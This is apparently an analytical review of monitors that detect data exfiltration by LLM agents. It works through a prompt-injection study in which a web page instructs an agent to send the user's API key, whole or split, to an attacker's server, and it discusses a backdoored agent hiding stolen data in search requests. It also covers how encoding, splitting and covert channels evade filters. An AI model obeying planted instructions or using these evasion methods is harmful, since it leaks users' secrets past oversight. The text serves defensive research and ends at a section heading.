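Lan and colleagues at eBay tested keyword and entropy filters on an agent under attack. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model that they ran on their own machine. It automatically fetched any web page whose address appeared in the conversation and added the page's text to the model's input. In every run, the user asked only for a summary of the page, but the page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send the user's API key to another server. The researchers controlled that server, so they could record what arrived.

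The instruction was in the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instruction called for the key whole or in four pieces. These options made 16 combinations, each with 30 runs.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer to the user was harmless and the data left only through the network request, so a filter that checks only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them. This result is a good argument for monitoring requests, and the researchers' server log directly supports it.

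The 88.1% is less useful as an estimate of risk in real products. The researchers put the secret in the model's input, gave the model almost no other instructions and inserted the page without cleaning it. They acknowledge that this setup favours the attacker, although elsewhere they call their success rates a lower bound because the attack text was so simple. They tested only one model, and others might follow injected instructions more or less often. Promptfoo, whose catalogue of attacks on language models includes this one, says it has no independent verification of the findings.

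### How the filters performed

To compare defences, the researchers ran one version of the attack 30 times under each of nine conditions. In this version, the instruction was in the page body, there were no redirects, and the key was sent whole. Two defences changed the model's input. One used a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that prohibited obeying web content, and the second used tags to mark web content as untrusted. The remaining defences checked each request before it was sent.

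The allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, contained three addresses at a fictional company and `example.com`. A defence called redirect detection blocked numerical network addresses, eight domain endings such as `.xyz`, and paths containing `exfil`, `collect`, `steal`, `leak` or `dump`. The keyword and entropy filters worked as described above.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Attempts blocked | Runs with data sent to the attacker's server |
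|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| System prompt | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Tags | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| System prompt and tags | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Allowlist | 30 | All | 0 |
| Redirect detection | 25 | All | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | All | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | None to block | 0 |
| All defences together | 0 | None to block | 0 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls are more reliable than warnings to the model. The allowlist result supports this, because the agent tried to contact the attacker in every run and failed every time. But that result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose a destination, `evil-collector.net`, that was plainly not on the list. They note that real attackers can use a hijacked legitimate site or a redirect from a trusted one, which this test did not include.

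The zero for the entropy filter doesn't show that the filter works, because the model made no attempts for it to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking parameters when such monitoring is active. But the filter acts only after the model has written a request, and nothing in the filter's definition says that the model is told about it. The model obeyed the hidden instruction in all 30 runs without a filter, so it should have obeyed about as often with one. Something else must have changed between the two conditions, perhaps the prompt or the way the researchers counted attempts. If the key was the sample key from the same paper, which has an entropy of 3.85 bits, the filter would have let it through.

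The keyword filter has the same problem to a lesser degree, with seven attempts where about 30 were expected. The researchers say it triggered in only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the key. If so, the reformatted keys would have passed the filter and reached the attacker's server, but the server received nothing. At most, the results show that the keyword filter stopped seven out of seven requests.

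The "redirect detection" filter caught the attack by matching a word in its URL, not by detecting a redirect, and this part of the experiment had no redirects. The attack sent its data to a path called `/collect`, and `collect` is one of the five words on the filter's list. Nothing else in the filter's definition fits `evil-collector.net`, which is not a numerical address and does not have one of the listed endings. The researchers had put their own attack's path on the list, so the filter's 25 successes are very weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks that use other names.

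Lan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.0%, meaning that in 120 runs on harmless pages, the agent sent no requests to the attacker's server. This is good evidence that the hidden instructions caused the leaks. However, a harmless page gives the agent no reason to contact that server, and the test did not count how often the filters blocked ordinary requests. A page about `authentication` or a long search query would have been a fairer test. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which tests detectors for leaked credentials, comes closer to such a test by measuring false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts that include legitimate requests to use tools.

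### Results for split keys

In half of the 480 runs, the hidden instruction told the agent to send the key in pieces, so that no single request contained all of it. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 185 of these 240 runs (77%), compared with 238 of the 240 runs in which it was told to send the key whole. Success fell most when the instruction was in the page's description, from 97% to 60% for pages that the agent reached directly. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer instruction and the need to track the pieces over several tool calls.

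Their main measure of stealth is Leak@k, the share of runs in which any fragment of the secret appears among the first *k* requests. Leak@1 fell from 96.7% for whole keys to 26.3% for split ones, a reduction of 73%. Leak@3 fell from 96.7% to 15.8%. The 15.8% can't be right under the paper's definition, because any run with a leak in the first request also has one in the first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. The researchers may have used a different definition for that figure or miscalculated it.

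Even the Leak@1 result is difficult to interpret. A run counts if its first request contains any fragment of the key, so a split attack that works as intended should count just like an unsplit one. The low figure could mean that the agent often sent something other than a piece of the key, in which case the attack failed, or that the measurement missed the pieces. Neither would show that splitting hides a successful leak. The share of runs in which all the pieces arrived would help most, but Lan and colleagues define this completion rate without reporting it. In their worked example, the four pieces, of four characters each, cover only 16 of the sample key's 20 characters.

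The paper's summary states that splitting "bypasses simple data loss prevention mechanisms" (filters that search outgoing traffic for sensitive data). The researchers did not test this, because they tried the filters only on whole keys. The claim is still plausible for their own filters. A piece of four characters scores at most 2 bits, and no piece in the example contains a listed keyword, so both filters would pass them all. Splitting would not affect the allowlist or the list of forbidden paths, which depend on where a request goes.

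### Other tests on agent traffic

Few researchers have measured comparable filters on agents' tool calls, and none of the available results isolates the effect of the tests described here. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a filter that compares the arguments of each tool call with 22 patterns before the call runs. The filter blocked all 48 attacks in a set that the researchers assembled themselves. Only two of those attacks were exfiltration, which is too few to show how reliably the filter detects it. A filter that missed half of all exfiltration attempts would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both.

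Only one of the 22 patterns is specifically for exfiltration. It combines an external URL with a 5 KB limit on data size, but a size limit can't distinguish a 29-character key from a search phrase. Another, content-based pattern searches for recognisable types of private data, such as e-mail addresses and API keys.

Yuan and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 harmless calls. Their filter flagged six (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled an attack because they contained the word OR. It flagged none of the file reads, text processing calls or requests to web services. This is encouraging, but the rate depends heavily on the mix of calls, and the result for web requests comes from only part of the 500.

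Waldrep reports results for Pipelock, his filter for traffic between agents and the network, in *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn*. His benchmark has 151 cases, 37 of them harmless. Pipelock blocked 96.2% of the attacks that the test setup could run and none of the harmless cases. It did less well on request headers, where it blocked 80% of attacks, and on request bodies, where it blocked 50% because it decoded only the outer layer of data encoded twice. With only 37 harmless cases, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 8%. Waldrep wrote both the filter and the benchmark, and nobody else had submitted scores when he published his.

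## False alarms in ordinary traffic

A benchmark with a few dozen harmless cases covers only a small part of what an agent sends in normal work. Legitimate requests often contain long or random-looking values, and some contain real secrets.

### Harmless requests that look like leaks

| Harmless request | What it carries | Why a detector may flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Download through a signed link | A signature that permits the download until the link expires | Length, randomness, parameter names |
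| Page that requires a login | A session token, which identifies the visitor from one request to the next | Randomness, the word `token` |
| Particular version of some source code | A commit hash, the 40-digit hexadecimal name that Git gives each saved version | Randomness |
| Link copied from an advertisement or newsletter | Analytics fields that identify the campaign and the click | Length, randomness |
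| Detailed web search | A full question | Length, entropy |
| Upload that the user asked for | A file in the body | Upload flag, size |

A signed link to a file in Amazon's cloud storage can fail several tests at once. Its parameters include `X-Amz-Credential`, and the keyword list in *Silent Egress* contains `credential`, so a filter that uses the list and ignores case would block the download. Another parameter holds the signature, usually 64 hexadecimal digits, which typically has an entropy of about 3.8 bits per character. A filter with an entropy threshold of 3.5 would flag it, but one with a threshold of 4.0 would not.

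A commit hash typically has a Shannon entropy of about 3.7 bits per character. Until 2021, GitHub's access tokens also consisted of 40 hexadecimal digits, so a detector could not distinguish a token from a commit hash by its form.

Signed links and session tokens are themselves secrets. Anyone with a signed link can download the file, and a stolen session token may let a thief into the visitor's account. As with the Larkbox key, a detector needs the destination to distinguish normal use from a leak.

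Uploads are just as ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to send a log file to a software vendor's support site, the command may have the same flags as one that steals data. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a similar problem with employees who give company data to AI services, since productive use and deliberate exfiltration go through the same interface. It cites the data security company Cyberhaven, which classed 34.8% of the data employees submitted to AI tools as sensitive. Most of those employees were presumably doing their jobs, so even a perfect test for sensitive data would raise many alarms on uploads that the sender intended.

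### How common random-looking values are

The best measurements come from web browsers. In *PURL*, Munir, Lee and colleagues (2023) crawled 20,000 websites to find values in URLs that identify users to advertisers. They counted each part of the path and each query parameter as a value. Requests to known advertising and tracking services contained 7.69 values on average, and other requests contained 4.68. More than 70% of the ordinary values had an entropy below 3 bits, compared with 8% of the tracking values.

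Most ordinary values therefore don't look random, but there are so many that those above the threshold can still outnumber the tracking values above it. The researchers' classifier labelled 196,890 of about 4.3 million values as tracking. If the entropy figures hold for that whole set, about 180,000 tracking values and up to 1.2 million ordinary values score 3 bits or more. Thresholds of 3.5 or 4.0 bits would flag fewer of both.

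An agent that controls a browser produces similar traffic, because web pages run scripts that send their own requests. curl downloads a page without running its scripts, so it sends far fewer tracking requests. An agent using curl can still copy a tracking ID from a link, though. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, Google introduced its click ID in 2010, and Meta and Microsoft later introduced their own.

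Comparing several users helps to identify harmless values, but the comparison is not always possible. In *Measuring UID Smuggling in the Wild*, Randall, Snoeren and colleagues (2022) looked for user IDs that trackers pass between websites in URLs. They simulated three users, one of whom visited every page twice. A value that was the same for different users could not be a user ID, and one that changed when the same user returned was probably a session ID. Where a value appeared in too few visits to compare, they used simpler filters to remove dates, web addresses and short strings.

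After all this, the researchers had to remove 577 of 1,581 values (36%) by hand because they were obviously not user IDs. One was `Dental_internal_whitepaper_topic`, which has an entropy of 3.63 bits, so a threshold of 3.5 would flag it. A filter on an agent's requests usually has no second user for comparison, so it has less information than the researchers did.

### Do encoded parameters cause many false alarms?

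Zhang and Pei's backdoored agent encodes stolen data and sends it in what look like search requests. In an appendix, they argue against trying to detect such leaks by looking for encoded values. They say this method "produces high false-positive rates" because applications routinely encode parameters for legitimate reasons, but they neither measure the rate nor cite a measurement of it.

The paper's false positive rates, from 0.1% to 1.2%, measure how often the backdoor activated by mistake on 5,000 harmless questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* repeats the figure for the two- and three-word triggers, below 0.3%, which readers could mistake for a detector's error rate. Zhang and Pei tested two security filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on the text that the agent retrieved, but not on its outgoing requests.

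In the main text, Zhang and Pei recommend much the same kind of detection that they dismiss in the appendix. They suggest flagging long opaque strings and values that look like base64, and limiting the entropy of URL parameters. They leave testing these measures to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether the false alarms would be tolerable.

The claim in the appendix is still plausible. In *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013), Snort, a program that monitors network traffic for attacks, raised 1,520 alarms on web requests with Unicode encoding and 3,104 on requests with non-standard characters. According to the study, most alarms of this kind are probably false. But the traffic is more than a decade old, and the alarm counts don't give a false positive rate. Testing the claim for agents would require running a detector on a large sample of their harmless requests.

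### The base-rate problem

Precision falls when real attempts are rare, and overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

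Axelsson applied the same reasoning to an office with a few dozen computers. He assumed they produced 1,000,000 log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which were intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and had a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Several detectors in published tests had rates ten to a thousand times higher than that, although the best came close.

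The same calculation works for an agent's tool calls. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 calls are exfiltration attempts, and that the detector has the error rates of Anthropic's full monitor, a 5.7% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate:

- Attempts caught: 10 × 0.943 ≈ 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- Precision: 9.43 / (9.43 + 4,000) ≈ 0.24%

About one alarm in 425 is real. Anthropic's first-stage filter has a lower miss rate, 1.8%, but a false positive rate of 8.5%. Used alone, it would catch nearly all ten attempts but raise about 85,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 8,700 would be real.

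Ten attempts per million calls is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers probably faces more attempts than one that works only on a company's own code. Axelsson also acknowledged that his estimate of how often intrusions occur was subjective. The table shows how precision changes with the assumed prevalence.

| Share of calls that are attempts | Precision, full monitor | Precision, first stage alone |
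|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.024% | 0.0012% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 10% |

When attempts are rare, precision is nearly proportional to their prevalence and depends far more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate. At ten attempts per million calls, catching all ten would raise the full monitor's precision from 0.24% to 0.25%, whereas halving its false positive rate would double its precision. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about nine false alarms per million calls, which would require a false positive rate more than 400 times lower.

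Precision also falls in real data when the values being sought are rare. When Munir and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of tracking and ordinary values, its precision was 98.6%. In their full labelled collection, where only 7.5% of the values were tracking, it flagged 60,523 tracking values correctly and 8,058 ordinary ones wrongly, for a precision of 88%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers checked the three most common apparent errors and found that the labels were wrong.

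A detector's false positive rate can also change with the traffic. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes how researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich tested Anthropic's monitor with instructions that ranged from precise to vague. The monitor flagged 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, about 50 times the rate that Anthropic measured in its employees' work. Yet 55% of the alarms were correct, because more than half of the actions in the test were dangerous. The tasks involved operations such as deleting code branches and restarting services, so the results are weak evidence about exfiltration.

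In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US military, the ordinary traffic stayed the same between training and testing while the attacks changed. Axelsson suspected that this made the false positive rates lower than they would be elsewhere.

### Ignored warnings and blocked work

If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, 4,000 false alarms take about 133 hours. Few people would stay attentive that long to find nine real attempts. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old security lore that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms.

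Users react similarly to warnings about individual links. OpenAI argues that a strict list of trusted sites leads to frequent warnings, which "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". Claude Code users approve most of the permission prompts they see.

A monitor that blocks requests doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but its errors interrupt the agent's work. Munir and colleagues tested two ways of removing values from requests on 50 websites. Removing every value from requests that matched advertising filter lists made some function unusable on four sites and caused minor faults on seven. Removing only the values that their classifier identified as tracking caused one serious fault and two minor ones. A monitor may therefore do less damage by removing only a suspicious value than by rejecting or emptying the whole request, provided that it picks the right value.

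The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long task. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. At 8.5% per call, a false alarm is almost certain. These figures assume that the calls are independent, but false alarms probably cluster because an agent often repeats similar requests.

False alarms are much less of a burden if they go to the agent instead of a person. When OpenAI can't confirm that a URL is already public, it may tell the agent to try a different website instead of showing the user a warning. If the agent finds the same documentation elsewhere, the false alarm has only delayed it by a few seconds. A company might accept 4,000 such delays per million calls even at a precision of 0.24%. Axelsson's requirement is strict largely because human patience is limited, so it applies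 less strongly here.

Blocking a request and letting the agent try another way works well when the information is available in several places. It doesn't help when a signed link is the only way to reach a file, or when the user wants to upload something to one particular service. An agent under an attacker's influence can also try another way, and its next request may get through. A single block is weak evidence, so it makes sense to call a person after several blocked requests in one task. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related compromise for human intruders, using waiting-time policies to avoid either acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting is safe only if the monitor blocks suspicious requests in the meantime, because a single request can carry a whole key.

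### Exceptions that become blind spots

The usual remedy for a recurring false alarm is an exception, like the one in Elastic's curl rule for any command that contains `Authorization`. An exception is safe only if everything it covers is harmless, but a single host or request can carry both tracking values and other values. In Munir and colleagues' crawl, values sent to google.com appeared in 122,028 tracking requests and 56,026 other requests. Of 51,736 requests with at least one known tracking parameter, only 248 contained no other values. An exception for a whole host or request therefore also covers values that nobody has examined.

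An exception for Amazon's signed links would remove the alarms on legitimate downloads, but a broad one could also cover storage that an attacker rents. The team could limit the exception to a single customer's storage, but would first have to find out exactly what triggered the alarm. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that false positives deserve the same close analysis as correctly detected attacks.

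Exempting known tracking parameters by name would prevent few of the false alarms that tracking causes, because the lists that browsers and ad blockers maintain identified only about 10% of the tracking values in Munir and colleagues' test. It would also let a key through if the agent sent it under one of the exempted names. Browsers such as Brave and Firefox use their lists to delete the parameters before sending a request. A fetch tool could do the same with click IDs, which would prevent the false alarms they cause without exempting any parameter.

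## Encoding, splitting and the limits of inspecting requests

Computer scientists studied programs that leak data long before AI agents or web addresses existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

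Some leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read, but others are harder to stop. The owner receives a copy of the bill, so a program that can influence the amount can hide a few digits in it. A program can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

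"A Note on the Confinement Problem" (Lampson, 1973) describes a program that can leak a customer's private data by encoding it in the bill for its services. An agent with private data and a fetch tool can similarly hide data in the address of a legitimate request. The order in which the agent visits pages and the pauses between visits are covert channels that can also carry data.

### Why the form of a parameter cannot settle the matter

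A sender can change how a value looks by encoding it, and the recipient can decode it without losing anything. The encoding also changes the entropy score, so the same key can be above a filter's threshold in one form and below it in another. A detector can reverse common encodings before it tests a value, but it has to stop at some point, as Pipelock did after one layer. It also can't reverse a private code that the sender and recipient have agreed on.

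Encryption makes exfiltration even harder to detect by inspecting requests. Without the key, nobody can distinguish well-encrypted data from random characters, so an encrypted customer list looks like a session token, and a filter has to flag both or allow both. Even a filter that flags every random-looking value can miss encrypted data, because the sender can represent it with ordinary words or page numbers, though this makes the message longer.

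Splitting a key across requests leaves too little in each one to judge whether it is leaking data. The pieces are too short to score highly for entropy, and a request that carries a single digit can look exactly like `page=3`. Splitting also requires longer instructions, which the agent in *Silent Egress* followed less reliably.

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) give an extreme example in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*. Computers use DNS, the domain name system, to find a server's network address. In the example, a hijacked computer looks up one of two ordinary names in the attacker's domain once a day, one beginning with `www` and the other with `mail`. The attacker reads the choice as the next bit of the stolen data, 0 or 1. Either lookup is normal, so no test on a single lookup could reveal the leak.

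All of this requires some planning by an attacker, so tests of form can still catch a key that an agent leaks by mistake.

### How much a choice of address can carry

Suppose the monitor forbids free text and lets the agent request only 36 fixed addresses, each a harmless page. If the recipient can observe which page the agent requests, and the agent and recipient share a code that gives each page a meaning, one request can distinguish 36 possibilities. A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One request therefore carries at most log₂ 36, or about 5.17, bits, and *k* requests carry at most *k* times as much.

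A random 128-bit key needs 128 / 5.17 = 24.8 requests, so 25 are enough. The table lists the figures for secrets of other sizes.

| Secret | Bits | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 |
| Six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 |
| 128-bit key | 128 | 25 |
| The 24 random characters of the Larkbox key | 142.9 | 28 |
| Compressed file of 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | About 15,500 |

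An agent reading documentation can easily make the 25 requests needed to steal a key, all for permitted pages, but it would not make the 15,500 needed to steal a file. A fixed list of addresses is therefore a strong defence against the theft of files but a weak one against the theft of keys.

Tightening the rules helps less than one might expect. Ten requests carry at most 51.7 bits. If the monitor forbids the agent from requesting any page twice, the number of possible sequences falls from 36¹⁰ to 36 × 35 × … × 27, but ten requests can still carry 49.7 bits. Sending the whole 128-bit key then takes 30 requests instead of 25. Halving the list to 18 pages, with repeats allowed, raises the number of requests needed to 31. A proxy could also collect ten requests for different pages and send them in random order. This would remove the information in the order, but the choice of pages would still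 carry 27.9 bits.

The timing of requests can carry additional data. Paxson and colleagues calculate that a computer sending one lookup a second can pass on about 108 kB a day through the gaps between lookups alone, if the recipient can measure them to a thousandth of a second. An agent probably controls its timing much less precisely, because the model's response time varies. But even if the recipient could distinguish only 16 different pauses, each request would carry another 4 bits, and sending the 128-bit key would take 14 requests.

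These figures are upper limits. To leak data this way, an agent must have instructions that include the code and must apply it correctly many times in a row. The recipient must also be able to observe the requests. If all 36 pages are on a server whose logs the attacker can't read, the attacker learns nothing from the agent's choices. Still, researchers have made real agents leak data through a choice of links.

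A partial leak may also do no harm. An attacker who has learned 51.7 bits of a 128-bit key after ten requests still has about 76 bits to guess, which is far too many. Limiting the total amount leaked can therefore protect a key.

### Counting the unpredictable part of web requests

Lampson considered forbidding a confined program from calling any other program, but thought this "quite impractical". He also considered letting the customer decide everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels, which might require slowing the program or adding pointless disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Lampson had already mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting how much the channels can carry.

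Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, applied this idea to web traffic. They thought that recognising sensitive data was impossible in general, so they measured the maximum amount of information a request could carry. Most of a typical request is predictable from the pages the computer has already received, its earlier requests and the rules of HTTP, so only the remainder can contain anything new. They developed the method in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009), and a patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), gives the details.

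| Part of the request | What counts as information |
|---|---|
| Headers that rarely change, such as the browser version | The full text the first time, then only changes |
| Address that matches a known link | 2 bits for the group of links it belongs to, plus log₂ *n* bits for a choice among the *n* links in the group |
| Address that matches no known link | The edits that turn the most similar known address into this one, plus the bits that identify the known address |
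| Text typed into a form | The full text |
| Timing | 6 bits if the previous request was at most 3 seconds earlier, 13 bits if it was up to about 100 seconds earlier |

In the Larkbox example, suppose the agent finds the documentation page through a link on a page with 36 links, within three seconds of its last request. Fetching the page counts as about 13 bits, or less than 2 bytes. The leak goes to an address of about 65 characters that resembles nothing the agent has received, so it counts as nearly 65 bytes. This difference doesn't depend on whether the key looks random or on the name of its parameter, and encrypting the key would not reduce the leak's count.

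However, typing the 63-character question about curl from the entropy table into a search engine would count as about 63 bytes. A high count shows only that a request has room for a secret.

Borders collected 30 days of web traffic from ten volunteers, who made 507,505 requests to 7,052 hosts. The average request was 980 bytes, of which the method counted 15.8. Compressing the requests with gzip, a standard compression program, left an average of 132 bytes, because gzip finds repeated text but can't identify the links on a page. The method still counted a few requests as very large, and the standard deviation of its counts was 287 bytes.

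Much of the improvement came from running the scripts on web pages to find the links they create. The earlier version of the method, which did not do this, counted 37,218 bytes in a half-hour session of web mail. The later version counted 3,964 bytes for the same number of requests. Some unpredictable data remained, such as random numbers that websites add to addresses so that browsers won't reuse an old copy.

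Borders also added a 100 kB leak, sent in short bursts, to a day of ordinary browsing. The leak was barely noticeable in the raw traffic but stood out clearly in the counted bytes. The patent application claims that, under this method, an attacker would have to take a year to leak what could otherwise blend into a week of traffic.

That is a large gain against the theft of documents, but a key is much smaller than a document. The counted information averages about 27 kB per person per day over the ten people and 30 days, enough to hold some 1,500 keys the size of Larkbox's. Borders sets no alarm threshold and says that finding one would take more research. The method also needs a decrypting proxy to inspect encrypted traffic.

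### A daily limit on DNS lookups

Paxson and colleagues set a threshold for DNS traffic and measured the drawbacks of using it. They chose DNS because nearly every network has to allow it. The attacker in their model controls a computer inside the network and the server that answers lookups for a domain such as `attacker.com`. Any name the computer looks up in that domain reaches the attacker, even if a firewall blocks all other traffic to the attacker's servers.

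Ordinary lookups vary too much for tests based on their form. On one day at a national research laboratory, 76,523 lookups had names of at least 100 characters, not counting the registered domain (such as `example.net`). Long, random-looking names came from antivirus software, a music service and a program that checks software licences.

Their procedure therefore groups a day's lookups by computer and registered domain, and estimates the total information in each group. It compresses the sequence of names with three standard programs and keeps the smallest result. Because the original sequence can be recovered from this result, the result must contain all the information in the names, whatever code the attacker used. The procedure does the same for the types of lookup and the gaps between lookups, measured to a hundredth of a second. If the combined size of the three results exceeds the threshold,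 an analyst looks at the domain.

Compressing billions of lookups takes a lot of computing, so a quick calculation removes most groups beforehand. For the names, the most information that a group can contain, in bytes, is

*I* = *C* + *L* log₂ *D* / 8

where *L* is the number of lookups, *D* the number of distinct names and *C* the total length of those names. The second term is the same capacity formula as for the 36 addresses, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The first term covers data written into the names themselves. The timing and the lookup types have similar formulas.

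To check the estimates, Paxson and colleagues sent files by four methods. One used only 16 names, each standing for 4 bits, and another used only the gaps between lookups. The estimates were 5% to 11% above the true amounts.

They then applied the procedure to 230 billion lookups from laboratories, universities and internet providers. It found 59 confirmed tunnels, the security term for hidden connections of this kind. None was proven to be used for theft. Staff at one laboratory had set up two to get free internet access on paid Wi-Fi networks, 42 belonged to a tool for avoiding censorship, and ten belonged to a company that offered free Wi-Fi access. The purpose of the other five was unclear.

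Three of the sites had records for individual computers, where the threshold was 4 kB a day per computer and domain. In a typical week, the procedure flagged 2.0 domains at an industrial laboratory, 1.1 at the national laboratory and 0.15 at a supercomputer centre. Over several years, the three sites flagged 833 domains, of which two were tunnels and four involved malicious software. Counting only the tunnels, the precision was 0.24%, as low as in the base-rate example of ten attempts per million tool calls. The workload was still light because there were so few alarms. The analysts also put each domain they had checked on a list of exceptions, and could usually dismiss a well-known company's domain at a glance. Adding up the lengths of the names without compressing them would have produced 200 times as many alarms.

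Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of domains to check. At the industrial laboratory, reducing it from 4,096 to 256 bytes raised the number from about two a week to about 100. Over the range tested, the number grew roughly in proportion to the threshold raised to the power −1.38. The random part of the Larkbox key takes up about 18 bytes. A threshold of 18 bytes would flag about 3,600 domains a week if the same relation held that far down, which nobody has tested.

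Paxson and colleagues' claim that their procedure has no false negatives applies only to leaks above the threshold of 4 kB a day from one computer to one domain. They acknowledge that an attacker can stay below that threshold, or divide the data among several domains or several hijacked computers. An attacker who takes over a domain on the exceptions list would also avoid an alarm.

### Information budgets for agents

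Both methods date from before language models could call tools, so their value for agents can only be inferred. In the most direct application, a monitor would estimate the information in each request, add it to a running total for the registered domain, and stop the agent or ask the user when the total passes a limit. Grouping requests by registered domain matters because an attacker can create any number of host names under one domain, but it works badly for public hosting services, whose customers may share a domain.

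A monitor can also join the fragments that an agent has sent to one destination and test them together. If the agent sends the Larkbox key in four pieces, each piece passes an entropy filter, but the joined key does not. The pieces can be joined in any order, since order doesn't affect entropy. However, joining also raises the score of harmless text. A few ordinary search phrases joined together will usually score above 4.0, so an entropy filter on joined values would flag many long tasks. Joining is more useful in a search for a known secret, although the pieces must then be in the right order, and the search fails if the agent has encoded them.

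An agent can get around totals for each destination by spreading a secret over many destinations. Paxson and colleagues suggest analysing all of a computer's lookups together, which for an agent would mean a budget for the whole session. The table shows what three budgets would allow if the agent used all of each one on a single kind of request. The figures leave out timing and the small overhead of identifying a group of links.

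| Budget | Choices among 36 links | Searches of 63 characters | Larkbox keys that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 bytes | 396 | 4 | 14 |
| 4,096 bytes | 6,338 | 65 | 229 |

The largest budget would barely affect most coding tasks and would prevent the theft of a customer database, but it would let out every key on a typical developer's machine. A budget of 64 bits would keep at least half of a 128-bit key unknown, but the agent would reach the limit after a dozen links. Counting 8 bits per character overstates the information in a search, because English text contains much less. Even at 1 bit per character, 64 bits would cover only one such search.

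Budgets also have to last longer than a session. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory, since otherwise it could collect data in one run and send it out in another. A coding agent may forget everything between sessions, but the key stays in the configuration file. If each session has a new budget of 64 bits, three sessions are enough to leak the Larkbox key, provided the agent reads suitable instructions each time. A daily total, or one that runs until the developer replaces the key, would close this gap but would also restrict long tasks further.

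An agent can do more within a small budget if its operator removes choices from the traffic. Borders suggests a proxy that downloads everything a page will need as soon as the browser requests the page, so that later requests never leave the network. An agent's operator could similarly download the entire Larkbox manual beforehand, so that the agent could read its pages in any order without leaking anything. Borders also proposes delaying each request by a random time of up to one second, which removes about 5 bits of timing information per request. Neither measure helps with web searches, because the operator can't predict what the agent will need to ask.

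Some secrets are too short to be protected by any practical limit on outgoing data. Whether a company intends to buy a competitor is a single bit, and an agent that knows the answer could reveal it by choosing which of two permitted pages to request.

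## Searching the request for the sensitive data itself

A detector given a key can search each request for it, however small the request is. Companies have long searched e-mail and web traffic this way, a practice called data loss prevention. Palo Alto Networks, which sells data loss prevention products, lists the usual methods as exact matching, document fingerprinting, pattern matching, trained classifiers, and character recognition for text in images. Another method is to plant decoy secrets.

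| Method | What the detector needs beforehand | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The format of each kind of secret | Anywhere the finished request is readable |
| Exact matching | The secret values, or hashes of them | The same, if the register is safe there |
| Fingerprints | Hashes of fragments from each private document | A point that also receives the contents of uploads, such as a decrypting proxy |
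| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples | Anywhere the finished request is readable, preferably with some surrounding text |
| Decoys | Fake secrets among the real ones | Anywhere the finished request is readable, or the service where a thief would try the decoy |

A search of the proposed tool call finds a key only if the agent has written it out, for instance in the address of a web-fetch call.

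### Patterns for known kinds of secret

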